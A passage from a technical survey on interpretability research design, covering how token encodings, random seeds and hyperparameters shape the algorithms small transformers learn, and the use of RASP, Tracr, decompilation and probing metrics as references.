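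The networks consistently learned one of two algorithms. In the associative algorithm, the network combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs of pairs, doubling the number combined with each layer. In the parity-associative algorithm, the network first works out whether the whole series of rearrangements amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. This rules out some of the possible final orders, and the network uses the associative method to find the right one among the rest. A probe can distinguish the two algorithms because it can read parity after a fixed number of layers only in the parity-associative one.

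Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity version. An experimenter who listed only algorithms from the literature would have had to label those runs "other" or, worse, misclassify them.

They describe the choice between the two algorithms as highly stochastic, though they could steer it by first training the network on a task that encouraged or discouraged the use of parity. An encoding might also steer it, for instance by marking each rearrangement as even or odd. Detecting this effect would take many runs per encoding, because both algorithms appear even when the encoding stays the same.

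### Seeds in digit-by-digit addition and subtraction

The 46 transformers that Quirke and colleagues studied seem to vary much less. The 27 accurate networks that could add shared the same sub-steps but used different heads. They also differed in timing and in unnecessary work, with some computing a carry signal that the algorithm doesn't need.

This agreement holds across different lengths of number and depths of network, which makes it more impressive. However, it covers only accurate networks, and the study was not a systematic test of seeds. The 46 networks used four seed values between them, and the seed usually changed together with the number of digits or training steps. Only four pairs appear to differ in the seed alone:

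| Task | Wrong answers per million | Attention heads used, counted at each position |
|---|---|---|
| 6-digit addition | 0 and 0 | 28 and 35 |
| 6-digit subtraction | 2 and 3,889 | 37 and 58 |
| 8-digit subtraction | 1 and 487 | 65 and 71 |
| 6-digit addition and subtraction, starting from an addition network | 0 and 5 | 72 and 60 |

Quirke and colleagues concluded from training losses that addition networks are not sensitive to the seed, and the one addition pair is consistent with this. Subtraction networks clearly are sensitive. With only one 6-digit subtraction network per encoding, the gap between 2 and 3,889 errors would have looked like a large encoding effect.

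### Three seeds, three conclusions

Even if every run reaches perfect accuracy, the networks may not have learned the same algorithm. Liao and Liang (2026) showed this with an artificial language in *Shortcut Before Circuit*. Suppose a text states three times that a box holds a key, and then once that it holds a coin. The correct answer to "What does the box hold?" is the latest value, the coin. In this language the latest value is also always the one stated least often, so a network could rely on either recency or rarity and be right every time.

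To separate the rules, Liao and Liang edited the texts so that the key appeared once and the coin several times. The coin was still correct because it was the latest value, but a network that relied on rarity should shift towards the key. They measured the share of 400 test texts on which this shift occurred, using three seeds for each of 25 versions of the language. The versions varied in how often the old value appeared and how far the latest statement was from the question.

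All 75 networks reached at least 99.9% accuracy, but in 13 of the 25 versions the share differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the most extreme version, the three seeds gave shares of 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. The sampling error from using 400 texts was only about 0.025, so significance tests on the lowest and highest runs would have supported opposite conclusions, each with a p-value below 10⁻⁵³. Testing more texts doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate for each run more precise.

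Liao and Liang attribute the disagreement to both rules giving the same answer on every training text, which means the loss can't distinguish them. Two correct addition algorithms also give the same answers on every example, but their losses can differ because the loss also depends on the network's confidence, and a network using the pizza algorithm is less confident about some pairs. The language was also designed to make the two rules indistinguishable, so arithmetic networks may well vary less between seeds.

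The timing of learning was much more consistent. With three copies of the old value, networks took roughly 4,200 to 6,100 steps on average, depending on the seed, to learn to look up the answer. With twelve or more copies, most took about 400. An encoding could similarly change how fast networks learn without reliably changing which algorithm they learn.

The results also depended on the training schedule and the time of measurement. With the same seed and data, doubling the length of the learning-rate schedule moved the share by up to 0.55. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last measurement before the network learned to look up values gave a share below 0.2, which could be mistaken for a clear preference for repeated values. In one run, the share rose from 0.34 to 0.86 between steps 10,000 and 12,000, long after the network had learned the task, while accuracy stayed at 100%. Measuring the share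 at several late checkpoints would reveal such changes.

### Grid cells and the choice of target

Neuroscience has had a similar dispute about an output encoding. Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. Several researchers had reported similar units in networks trained on path integration, the task of tracking one's position from one's own movements. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged these reports in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*. They found that networks almost always solved the task but almost never learned grid-like units unless the experimenter chose and tuned the target readout (the form in which the network has to report its position) to produce them. They based this conclusion partly on large hyperparameter sweeps.

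An earlier paper, *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), placed less importance on the encoding. In its experiments, the most important settings were the learning rate and the gradient clipping threshold, which limits the size of each update. Units with square grids became widespread when the learning rate was high and gradients were not clipped. The paper also cites work in which the data encoding was not critical.

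The studies reach different conclusions about the encoding, but they find that hyperparameters have a large effect. If grid-like units need both a suitable target and suitable training settings, the two factors interact, and comparing targets at a single setting could show a large effect or none, depending on the setting.

### Tuning each encoding

Giving two encodings identical hyperparameters can favour one of them. Suppose single-token networks train best at a learning rate of 0.001 and digit networks at 0.0003, and that with either encoding, 80% of runs learn rotation at the better rate and 20% at the other. An experimenter who uses 0.001 throughout will find that single tokens raise the share of runs that learn rotation by 60 percentage points, while one who uses 0.0003 will find that they lower it by the same amount. If the experimenter trains each encoding at its own best rate, the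 share is 80% for both.

Each arm should get the same hyperparameter search, with the same number of settings from the same ranges, the same number of seeds per setting, and the same rule for choosing the best setting. If one arm does best at the edge of a range, the experimenter should extend the range for both. The choice should depend on validation accuracy and not on which algorithm the networks learned, since the algorithm is the outcome under study. The experimenter should then train new networks at the chosen settings with new seeds, because the best score in a search is usually partly due to luck.

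But tuning can leave the arms with different settings that themselves affect the algorithm. For example, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay for ordinary attention as for constant attention. These settings might explain some of the remaining difference between the networks, or they might hide a larger one.

The best remedy is to report the whole grid, giving the share of runs that learned each algorithm or failed for every combination of encoding and setting. In the learning-rate example, a reader would then see that the effect reverses. The average over the grid also estimates the effect for a typical setting, although it depends on which settings the grid includes. With two encodings, 18 settings and ten seeds per setting, the grid takes 360 runs. This is realistic for small networks, but the compute can still be substantial. Zhong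 and colleagues used 226 GPU-days for their whole project.

### Which seeds to vary

One seed number often controls several random choices, and changing it changes all of them. Using separate seeds shows which choice matters:

- The initialisation seed sets the starting weights.
- The order seed sets the order of the training examples.
- The split seed decides which questions are for training and which are for testing.

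Not every experiment has all three. Zhong and colleagues used the entire training set at every step, so the order of examples could not affect the result. Quirke and colleagues generated new examples throughout training, so a data seed would determine both which examples a network sees and their order.

An experimenter could train each encoding on five splits with the same five initialisation seeds on each, for 25 runs per encoding. If the algorithm varies mostly between splits, then 25 initialisations on a single split would give false confidence in the result. (A later section covers how many runs a given claim needs.)

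If both arms use the same split and order, as recommended earlier, runs on the same split are matched, so you can compare the encodings within each split.

Using the same initialisation seed usually doesn't create such a match, because the parameters have different shapes. In the network for addition modulo 113 described earlier, the embedding table has 114 × 128 = 14,592 weights with single tokens and 11 × 128 = 1,408 with decimal digits. If the program fills this table first, the next layer starts with the 14,593rd random number in one network and the 1,409th in the other. That layer's starting weights are therefore unrelated, even though both runs use seed 7.

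Seeding each layer separately can give the attention and MLP layers the same starting weights under both encodings. However, these layers receive different vectors at a different number of positions, so the runs may still have unrelated outcomes. Baeumel and colleagues' joint vocabulary makes all the weight shapes equal, but digit networks and whole-number networks still use different rows of the embedding table. The experimenter can check whether runs with the same seed tend to have similar outcomes under both encodings, and should treat them as independent if they don't.

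## Hand-written programs and compiled transformers as references

Researchers have to infer a trained network's algorithm, and they can get it wrong. The published clock network, for example, turned out not to be a pure clock. A reference implementation is a program or network that somebody wrote by hand, so researchers know its algorithm from the start. They can also write the simplest program for a task under each encoding before training, and the differences between the programs suggest what the encoding will change.

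### RASP

RASP, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Each variable holds one value for every position in the input. Two variables exist from the start: `tokens` holds the input symbols, and `indices` holds the positions, counted from 0. There are three main operations:

- An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, like an MLP layer. For example, `3 * indices` turns 0, 1, 2 into 0, 3, 6.
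- `select(keys, queries, test)` compares every pair of positions and records which positions each one should read from, like an attention pattern.
- `aggregate(selector, values)` averages the values at the selected positions. If there are none, the result is 0.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, use this program, which computes the fraction of symbols so far that are an x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
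prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input xacx, it runs as follows:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `indices` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected by `prevs` | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can still work step by step if the answer has several tokens.

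### Addition in two digit orders

In three-digit addition with one token per digit, writing the lowest digit first turns 347 + 258 = 605 into 743+852=506. The program below runs at the equals sign and at each answer digit after it, and `answer` is the next digit to write. The program treats the plus and equals signs as 0.

```
a      = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 7, ==), tokens)
b      = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 3, ==), tokens)
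a_prev = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 8, ==), tokens)
b_prev = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 4, ==), tokens)
carry  = (a_prev + b_prev > tokens)
answer = (a + b + carry) mod 10
```

The first four lines fetch the two digits of the current column and the two digits of the previous one.

| Symbol just read | `a + b` | `a_prev + b_prev` | `carry` | `answer` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| = | 7 + 8 | 0 + 0 | 0 | 5 |
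| 5 | 4 + 5 | 7 + 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 + 2 | 4 + 5 | 1 | 6 |

The program needs only one comparison to tell whether the previous column overflowed, so it doesn't have to trace carries back to the units column. The previous column overflowed if and only if its answer digit is smaller than the sum of its two digits.

With the highest digit first, the input is 347+258= and the lower answer digits come last, so the program has to find the carry in the question itself:

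```
sums    = tokens + aggregate(select(indices, indices - 4, ==), tokens)
stops   = indices if sums != 9 and 4 <= indices <= 6, else 99
nearest = minimum of stops over select(indices, indices - 3, >)
carry   = (aggregate(select(indices, nearest, ==), sums) > 9)
answer  = (aggregate(select(indices, indices - 3, ==), sums) + carry) mod 10
```

The column sums are 5, 9 and 15. A column that sums to 9 passes on whatever carry it receives, so the program skips it and uses the nearest lower column whose sum is not 9. For the first answer digit, this is the units column. Its sum of 15 produces a carry, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6.

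The first program can do all its lookups in a single attention layer. The second needs three successive rounds of attention to add up the columns, find the nearest column that settles the carry, and read that column's sum.

However, these differences depend on which elementwise functions the language permits. RASP permits any function, so a program could fetch all six digits at once and look up the answer in a table with a million entries, which would be short in either digit order. With one token per number, the shortest program is `answer = a + b`, which doesn't show how the network adds. Program lengths are only comparable across encodings if the operations in each line are about equally easy for a transformer.

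### Predicting length generalisation

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, introduced RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP meant to contain only operations a transformer can easily learn. Its variables are small whole numbers, and the only arithmetic programs can do with positions is to compare them or move to a neighbouring one. Unlike RASP, it lets `aggregate` compute minimums and maximums as well as averages.

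Neither addition program above is valid RASP-L, because both use fixed offsets such as `indices - 7`. These offsets are correct only for three-digit numbers. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by adding index hints, letters that mark each digit's place. With hints, 54 + 37 becomes a5b4+a3b7, and a program can find matching digits by their letters in numbers of any length.

Their conjecture concerns length generalisation, the ability to solve longer problems than those in training. It says that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalise in this way if three conditions hold:

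1. A single transformer can compute the correct next token for inputs of every length.
2. The computation is simple enough to write in RASP-L.
3. The training data are diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Zhou and colleagues call the conjecture phenomenological, meaning that the existence of a program predicts behaviour, whatever the mechanism. The conjecture can therefore hold even if the trained weights don't resemble the program.

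They tested seven tasks and could write a simple program for four of them: counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a sequence without repeats. Networks generalised on those four and failed on the other three: ordinary addition, parity, and copying sequences made of only two symbols. The two copying tasks suggest that the encoding matters. If each number in a list of distinct numbers is one token, no token repeats, so a network can copy the list by finding the current token in the original and writing the one after it. In binary digits, the same list consists of two symbols that repeat constantly, so this method no longer works. The conjecture therefore predicts that copying will generalise better with one token per number.

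For addition with index hints, Zhou and colleagues compared both digit orders on 50-digit problems with the longest possible chain of carries. With the lowest digit first, most of the 20 runs at each training length solved these problems once training included numbers of more than 40 digits. No run generalised with the highest digit first. This fits the difference between the two programs, but it was not a blind prediction, because researchers already knew that the lowest-first order was easier.

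Random numbers rarely produce long carry chains, so a program that handles only short ones fits most of the training data. Guided by the third condition, Zhou and colleagues made all chain lengths equally common in training, and networks that write the highest digit first then also generalised to the hard problems. As in the GCD sweep, better training data reduced the effect of the encoding.

One weakness is that "no simple program exists" may only mean that nobody has found one. Later versions are more formal. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that uses C-RASP, a dialect limited to counts and true-or-false values. In this work, length generalisation tracks whether C-RASP can express the task, which researchers can sometimes prove. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) defines n-RASP-L,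 an extension that covers copying, parity and addition. Its networks used more steps for harder problems and generalised to longer inputs better than the baselines. So a prediction for an encoding also depends on the architecture.

The conjecture makes no prediction for encodings that give every question the same length, such as one token per number in modular addition, because there are no inputs of greater length to generalise to. The conjecture also can't identify the learned algorithm, because a network might generalise with a different program from the one the experimenter wrote.

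### How Tracr builds a transformer

Tracr is a compiler by Lindner and colleagues that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. For the program that counts x's, it does the following:

1. It draws a graph of which variables depend on which. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`.
2. It lists the values each variable could take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite.
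3. It translates each operation separately, turning elementwise operations into MLP blocks and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers so that every variable is ready before another block needs it.
5. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses anywhere in the network.
6. It combines the blocks into ordinary weight matrices.

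A variable can be categorical or numerical. A categorical variable uses one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable uses one dimension and stores its value as a magnitude. In the example, 12 of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

An attention head normally computes scores for pairs of positions and turns them into weights that sum to 1. Tracr gives higher scores to pairs that pass the selector's test and multiplies all scores by 100. The selected positions then get almost equal weights and the others get almost none, so the head computes the average that `aggregate` specifies. If no position passes the test, the head attends to a special token at the start of the sequence. For elementwise operations, the MLP works as a lookup table on categorical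 variables and approximates the function with straight-line segments on numerical ones.

The compiled network has four blocks, in the order attention, MLP, attention, MLP. The first and last do nothing, but Tracr includes them because its transformers always alternate attention and MLP blocks, starting with attention.

### Using references in an encoding comparison

A compiled network can serve as a positive control, a case in which a working method must find a mechanism known to be there. Suppose an experimenter plans to look for carries with probes and activation patching. They can first test these methods on a compiled version of the lowest-first addition program, which contains a carry in a known place. If patching this carry doesn't change the next answer digit, the analysis has a bug. Conmy and colleagues tested an automatic circuit-finding method on Tracr networks in this way.

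References can also show how much a metric changes when the algorithm stays the same and only the encoding differs. For example, the lowest-first program works in binary if one replaces "mod 10" with "mod 2" and adjusts the offsets. Sums up to 999 need three decimal digits or ten binary ones:

| Compiled lowest-first addition | Decimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Input symbols, without the start token | 12 | 4 |
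| Positions the network reads | 10 | 31 |
| Dimensions for symbols and positions | 22 | 35 |
| Entries in the table for `a + b` | 100 | 4 |

By the number of dimensions, the decimal network looks simpler, and by the size of the lookup table, the binary one does. Yet both follow the same steps. If trained networks differ by similar amounts on these metrics, this is not evidence that they learned different algorithms. (A later section compares program size with other measures of how clean a mechanism is.)

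Finally, a program is a hypothesis about how trained networks work. The lowest-first program uses the most recent answer digit to decide whether there is a carry, and we can test whether a network does the same without access to its internals. In 743+852=, we let the network write 5 and 0, then replace the 0 with a 9 before it writes the last digit. The previous column's digits add up to 9, which is not greater than the replacement digit, so the program now finds no carry and writes 5 instead of 6. A network that works out the carry from the question would still write 6. In the highest-first program, changing earlier answer digits should have no effect.

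Running this test on many seeds would show how often networks use each method. A network that passes may still differ from the program, so the experimenter should also patch the internal variables that the program predicts.

### How compiled networks differ from trained ones

Compiled weights are mostly zeros, while trained weights are dense and have little visible structure. A method may therefore work on compiled networks only because they are unusually tidy. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network on about 533,000 pairs of random programs and compiled weights to recover the program from the weights. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26% exactly and found a program with the same behaviour for 73%. They acknowledge that ordinary trained weights look very different, and they did not show that the method works on trained weights.

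Lindner and colleagues reply that tests on compiled networks are a minimum requirement, and that a method still needs other tests after passing them. A method that fails is unlikely to be reliable on trained networks, although they add that it could also fail because it relies on features that only trained networks have. Rotating the residual stream would make the compiled networks harder to read, since variables would no longer line up with individual dimensions.

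They also compressed the networks by inserting a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions and training only that matrix. For the program that counts x's, 6 dimensions worked about as well as the original 14. The compressed network kept the variables it needed mostly separate and dropped the input symbols that don't affect the answer.

Compressing a transformer compiled from a sorting program produced a network that sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 means the same direction). The original stored each number's target position as a category, whereas the compressed network seemed to store it as a magnitude. Training had therefore changed this representation, even though the loss penalized differences from the original at every layer. An experimenter who uses a compressed network as a reference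 has to check that it still follows the program.

Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in depth, so a compiled network's depth is a poor predictor of how many layers a trained one needs. Half of the layers in the compiled x-counting network do nothing. The lowest-first addition program would probably need three or four pairs of attention and MLP layers in Tracr, which handles at most two inputs per elementwise operation and first computes offsets such as `indices - 7` in an MLP. A trained network could get these offsets directly from its learned position vectors. The number of attention rounds that have to follow each other, counted as above, is probably a better guide.

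The clock algorithm fits RASP only partly. A programmer can store the cosine and sine of each number's angle as numerical variables and multiply them elementwise. But RASP selectors either include a position or exclude it, so they can't express the multiplication that a trained network performs by varying its attention weights. A programmer also has no reason to prefer the clock in RASP, because `(a + b) mod 113` is a single operation that the clock, the pizza and a plain lookup table all implement. RASP programs are more useful for comparing how networks move and combine digits than for comparing how they add two numbers within one layer.

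Training a network to follow a chosen program gives a more realistic reference. Gupta and colleagues did this in 2024 for InterpBench, a collection of transformers with known circuits. They trained each network to respond to internal interventions as the program would, and to keep components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. The resulting weights look more like ordinary trained weights than Tracr's do. But because the training forces the network to use the program, we can't tell from these networks which algorithm a network would have learned by itself.

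### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without knowing what that algorithm is. They call an algorithmic description of a network an interpretation, and treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

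The test first generates variants of each network that should keep its interpretation, for example by changing components outside its circuit. It then checks whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. It measures closeness by how well a linear transformation can turn one set into the other. If the two networks have the same interpretation, each network's own variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score, called congruity, near 1. If their interpretations differ, its own variant should nearly always be closer, which gives a congruity near 0.

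To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two count. Using Gupta and colleagues' technique, they made 100 variants of each program, all with at least 96% accuracy. Congruity was high between variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. This is good evidence that the method can separate known algorithms and detect degrees of similarity.

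They then applied it to language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

Using this test to compare encodings would be risky. All variants of a decimal network read decimal digits, so their activations may resemble each other more than those of any binary network, even if all the networks use the same algorithm. Congruity would then be close to 0 because of the encoding alone. The six calibration programs all read the same inputs, so they don't test for this effect. A better calibration would implement one program in both encodings, make variants of each, and measure congruity between the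 two groups at matching points, such as just before the first answer token. If congruity is low even between these groups, a low score between trained networks would be weak evidence that their algorithms differ.

### Turning trained networks back into programs

Huang and colleagues do the reverse of Tracr by turning an ordinary trained transformer into a program. Their target language, Decompiled RASP (D-RASP), keeps RASP's basic operations but is closer to a real network, because attention weights can take any value between 0 and 1, variables hold vectors of real numbers, and each selector uses a matrix that scores pairs of values. The matrices usually refer to tokens or positions, so a reader can see, for example, that a head attends to a token equal to the current one.

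The first step translates the network exactly into a program, with a variable for each route that information can take through the attention heads and layers. The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the program had 56 lines for a one-layer network with four heads and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network.

GPT-2-style networks contain layer normalisation, which rescales the activations by an amount that depends on the input. Huang and colleagues replace this amount with a learned constant, and their translation works only if this replacement barely changes the network's behaviour.

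The second step removes whatever the network doesn't need:

1. Each connection gets an adjustable gate, and cutting a connection replaces its signal with a learned constant. Training the gates balances two goals, keeping the output distribution close to the original network's and using few connections.
2. The pruning starts with whole components, moves on to routes through them, and ends with individual comparisons inside attention heads. This avoids ever writing out the full program.
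3. The method tries to split each remaining MLP into parts with a single input and to replace these with simple known functions, such as one that keeps only the largest entry of a vector.
4. It also tries to replace the matrices with simple ones, such as "key equals query". About a third of the selectors in the final programs have such a replacement.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if some program matches the network's output at every position that counted in training, on at least 90% of inputs. They keep the shortest such program. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program both shrank to three lines, which count the symbols and pick the most common. For copying a sequence without repeats, the method recovered the strategy Zhou and colleagues had proposed, which is to find where the current token appeared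 before and write the token that followed it.

They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150, keeping the best-generalising network for each task:

| | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, network generalised | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, network did not generalise | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, network generalised | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, network did not generalise | 3 | 0 |

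(A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets.)

This supports the idea that networks which generalise often contain short programs, and it is more direct evidence than accuracy alone. But Huang and colleagues also trained ten seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, and at least three of these runs gave a program without generalising. On one copying task, three of the ten runs generalised but gave no program. A network trained on a formal language that C-RASP can't express still reached 100% accuracy on longer strings, perhaps because the test strings were too easy.

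The failures are also ambiguous. A program has to match the network on long inputs too, where a network that doesn't generalise may behave erratically. Huang and colleagues repeated the process using only short inputs for six networks that were nearly perfect on them. Three then passed the first pruning stage and three still failed. The failure on binary addition is even less informative, because that network solved only 50% of problems at the training lengths and so hadn't learned an addition algorithm to recover.

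### Decompilation for an encoding study

The repeated runs suggest why programs are a better unit of comparison than circuits:

| Task (ten seeds each) | Decompiled | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying without repeats | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 9 | 5 | 4 |

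For the first two tasks, every seed led to the same program, although the circuits differed, much as in Quirke and colleagues' addition networks. An encoding study could decompile every run in each arm and report how many succeeded, how long the programs were, and how often each program appeared. It could also compare the decompiled programs with those written before training.

Addition would be a natural place to start. The experimenter could train digit networks in both orders with index hints, check that they generalise, and see whether the lowest-first networks yield a program that infers the carry from the last answer digit. Nobody has shown that the method works on addition, and Huang and colleagues' tasks don't include modular addition, so the method is also untested on the clock algorithm.

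The 90% criterion is too loose for this purpose. In three-digit addition that keeps only the last three digits of the sum, a program that checks for carries only in the neighbouring column goes wrong when the tens digits add up to 9 and the units column produces a carry. With random digits, this happens in 0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5% of questions, so the faulty program would agree with a perfect network on 95.5% of questions and pass. The experimenter should also require a match on questions with long chains of carries. Otherwise, the shortest passing program may leave out the step that differs between encodings.

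Layer normalisation could also make the encoding appear to change the algorithm when it does not. If networks trained with one encoding depend more on layer normalisation, fewer of them will decompile, whatever algorithm they use. Training all the networks without layer normalisation would avoid this, provided they still learn the task.

A relabelling control is also useful here. Randomly renaming the tokens doesn't change the matrix of a selector that matches equal tokens, but it scrambles the matrix of a selector that matches each number with the next larger one. The method may then fail to identify the scrambled matrix as a simple one and report a messier program for the same algorithm. As in the search for circles, the experimenter should undo the renaming first.

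## Measuring how clean a mechanism is

A researcher who says that digits give a "cleaner" mechanism than whole-number tokens might mean, for example, that the embeddings consist of fewer waves or that a small circuit accounts for most of the model's performance. The field has no agreed measure of cleanness, and an encoding can score well on any of the usual ones for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

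| Measure | What a good score indicates | How the encoding can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of waves | The embeddings have a simple periodic shape | A small vocabulary allows only a few waves |
| Probe accuracy above chance | A quantity is easy to read off the activations | The input may already spell out the quantity |
| Success of variable swaps | The network uses a variable as a hypothesis predicts | With few positions, a swap can move the whole answer |
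| Circuit size at fixed faithfulness | Few connections do the work | Longer inputs need more connections |
| Program length at fixed match | The behaviour has a short description | One encoding may suit the programming language better |

### Concentration in a few waves

If wave k in the Fourier transform of the embeddings has a share pₖ of the total power, the effective number of waves is

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

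The measure equals 2 when two waves split the power evenly and 1.4 when they split it 90/10. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses the same formula, under the name participation ratio, to count the directions that an attention head's outputs span.

This measure suits modular addition with one token per number, because both the clock and the pizza algorithm place numbers on circles. It can mislead when the networks being compared have vocabularies of different sizes. The embeddings of 113 numbers can contain 56 different waves, but those of ten digits can contain only five. Random embeddings would score about 56 for the numbers and 4.9 for the digits. A single-token network that scores 6 is highly ordered, while a digit network with a lower score of 4.9 is no more ordered than random embeddings. Dividing each score by its random value gives 0.11 and 1, which ranks the networks correctly.

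The score also depends on the order in which the researcher lists the tokens, so the researcher first has to undo any renaming, as in the search for circles. For multiplication modulo a prime, this means sorting the numbers by their exponents.

### Strong waves without separate classes

Strong waves in the embeddings don't guarantee that a network can tell numbers apart by their remainders. Fu and colleagues proved this for N embeddings and a period T that divides N. They defined Φ_T as the total power of the waves that repeat every T numbers. When the embeddings are grouped by their numbers' remainders modulo T, Φ_T/N equals the variance between the group means. If a linear probe can separate the groups perfectly, their means must differ, so Φ_T must be above zero. But Φ_T doesn't depend on how widely the embeddings spread within each group, so the groups can overlap even when Φ_T is large.

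Their proof uses one-dimensional embeddings. For T = 2, a simple case is e(n) = (n mod 2) + B × ⌊n/2⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

| | Even numbers 0, 2, 4 | Odd numbers 1, 3, 5 | Φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 1, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.5 |
| B = 1.2 | 0, 1.2, 2.4 | 1, 2.2, 3.4 | 1.5 |

With B = 0.1, a single cut between 0.2 and 1 separates the even numbers from the odd ones. With B = 1.2, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, so the best cut gets four of the six right. With 1,000 numbers arranged this way, the best cut gets 501 right, which is barely better than guessing.

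Another part of the theorem, that no linear probe can beat chance if the power Φ_T is zero, is slightly too strong. Suppose the even numbers are at 1, 1 and −2 and the odd ones at −1, −1 and 2. Both groups have a mean of zero, but a threshold at zero still classifies four of the six numbers correctly. The proof does establish that zero power rules out perfect separation.

Fu and colleagues found the same gap in practice. They trained several networks, including a transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads one token at a time), on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer. Yet after correction for guessing, a probe for remainders modulo 10 scored 0.85 on the transformer and about zero on the LSTM.

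The Fisher ratio explains the difference. It is the variance between group means divided by the variance within groups, measured along the direction where this ratio is largest. In the example above, it is 37.5 for B = 0.1 and 0.26 for B = 1.2. The LSTM's ratio for remainders modulo 10 was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, raised the LSTM's probe score to 0.39.

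The Fourier spikes may not come from learning about numbers. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, while preserving how often each number occurred overall, the transformer's spikes remained but its probe scores fell to chance. Modular addition data in which every number is equally common doesn't have this pattern in its counts. But the mathematical difference between Fourier power and separability applies to any embeddings, so an encoding study should report the Fisher ratio or a probe score alongside Fourier power.

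### What probes add to an untrained network

After the correction for guessing described earlier, a probe with 75% accuracy scores 0.5 for parity and 0.75 for remainders modulo 113. But the correction doesn't account for information that the encoding provides, such as the last digit of a base-8 number, which is the number's remainder modulo 8.

Darade and Thorat used untrained networks as a baseline. Their probes predicted numerical quantities, so they measured success by R², the share of the variation that a probe explains. They defined the gain from training as

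(R² trained − R² untrained) / (1 − R² untrained).

If a probe reaches 0.8 on the untrained network and 0.9 on the trained one, training has closed half of the remaining gap.

In their digit-extraction task, the answer is ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B, where N is the number, B the base and D the position of the digit (0 for units). For N = 37, B = 2 and D = 2, 37/4 rounds down to 9, which is odd, so the digit is 1. This formula suggests an algorithm that computes the power Bᴰ, then the quotient N/Bᴰ, then the remainder.

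At the token that gives D, probes recovered the power with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with 0.96. A linear prediction from N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50, so the quantities weren't simply copies of the inputs. However, much of this information was already readable in untrained networks, so a high R² alone doesn't show that training produced it. Training closed 98% of the remaining gap for the power, but at most 33% for the quotient.

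### Swapping a hypothesised variable

A swap test uses activation patching to replace the value of one hypothesised variable with its value from another question, called the donor. The success rate is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the hypothesised algorithm predicts.

While the network computes 347 + 258 = 605, we can replace its carry from the units column with the one from a donor sum, 341 + 251 = 592, where that carry is 0. If the swap changes only this carry, the network should answer 595, because the units digit stays 5 and the tens column gives 4 + 5 = 9, with nothing carried into the hundreds. This pair is useful because the predicted answer differs from both original answers. If the network answered 592, the swap would have moved more than the carry.

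Darade and Thorat used swaps to test whether the answer positions receive the quotient from the token for D. At all ten layers, they replaced what the answer positions read from this token with the donor's version, leaving everything else unchanged. The donor differed from the original question in only one of the three inputs:

| Input that differs | Keeps the original answer | Gives the donor's answer |
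|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.8% |

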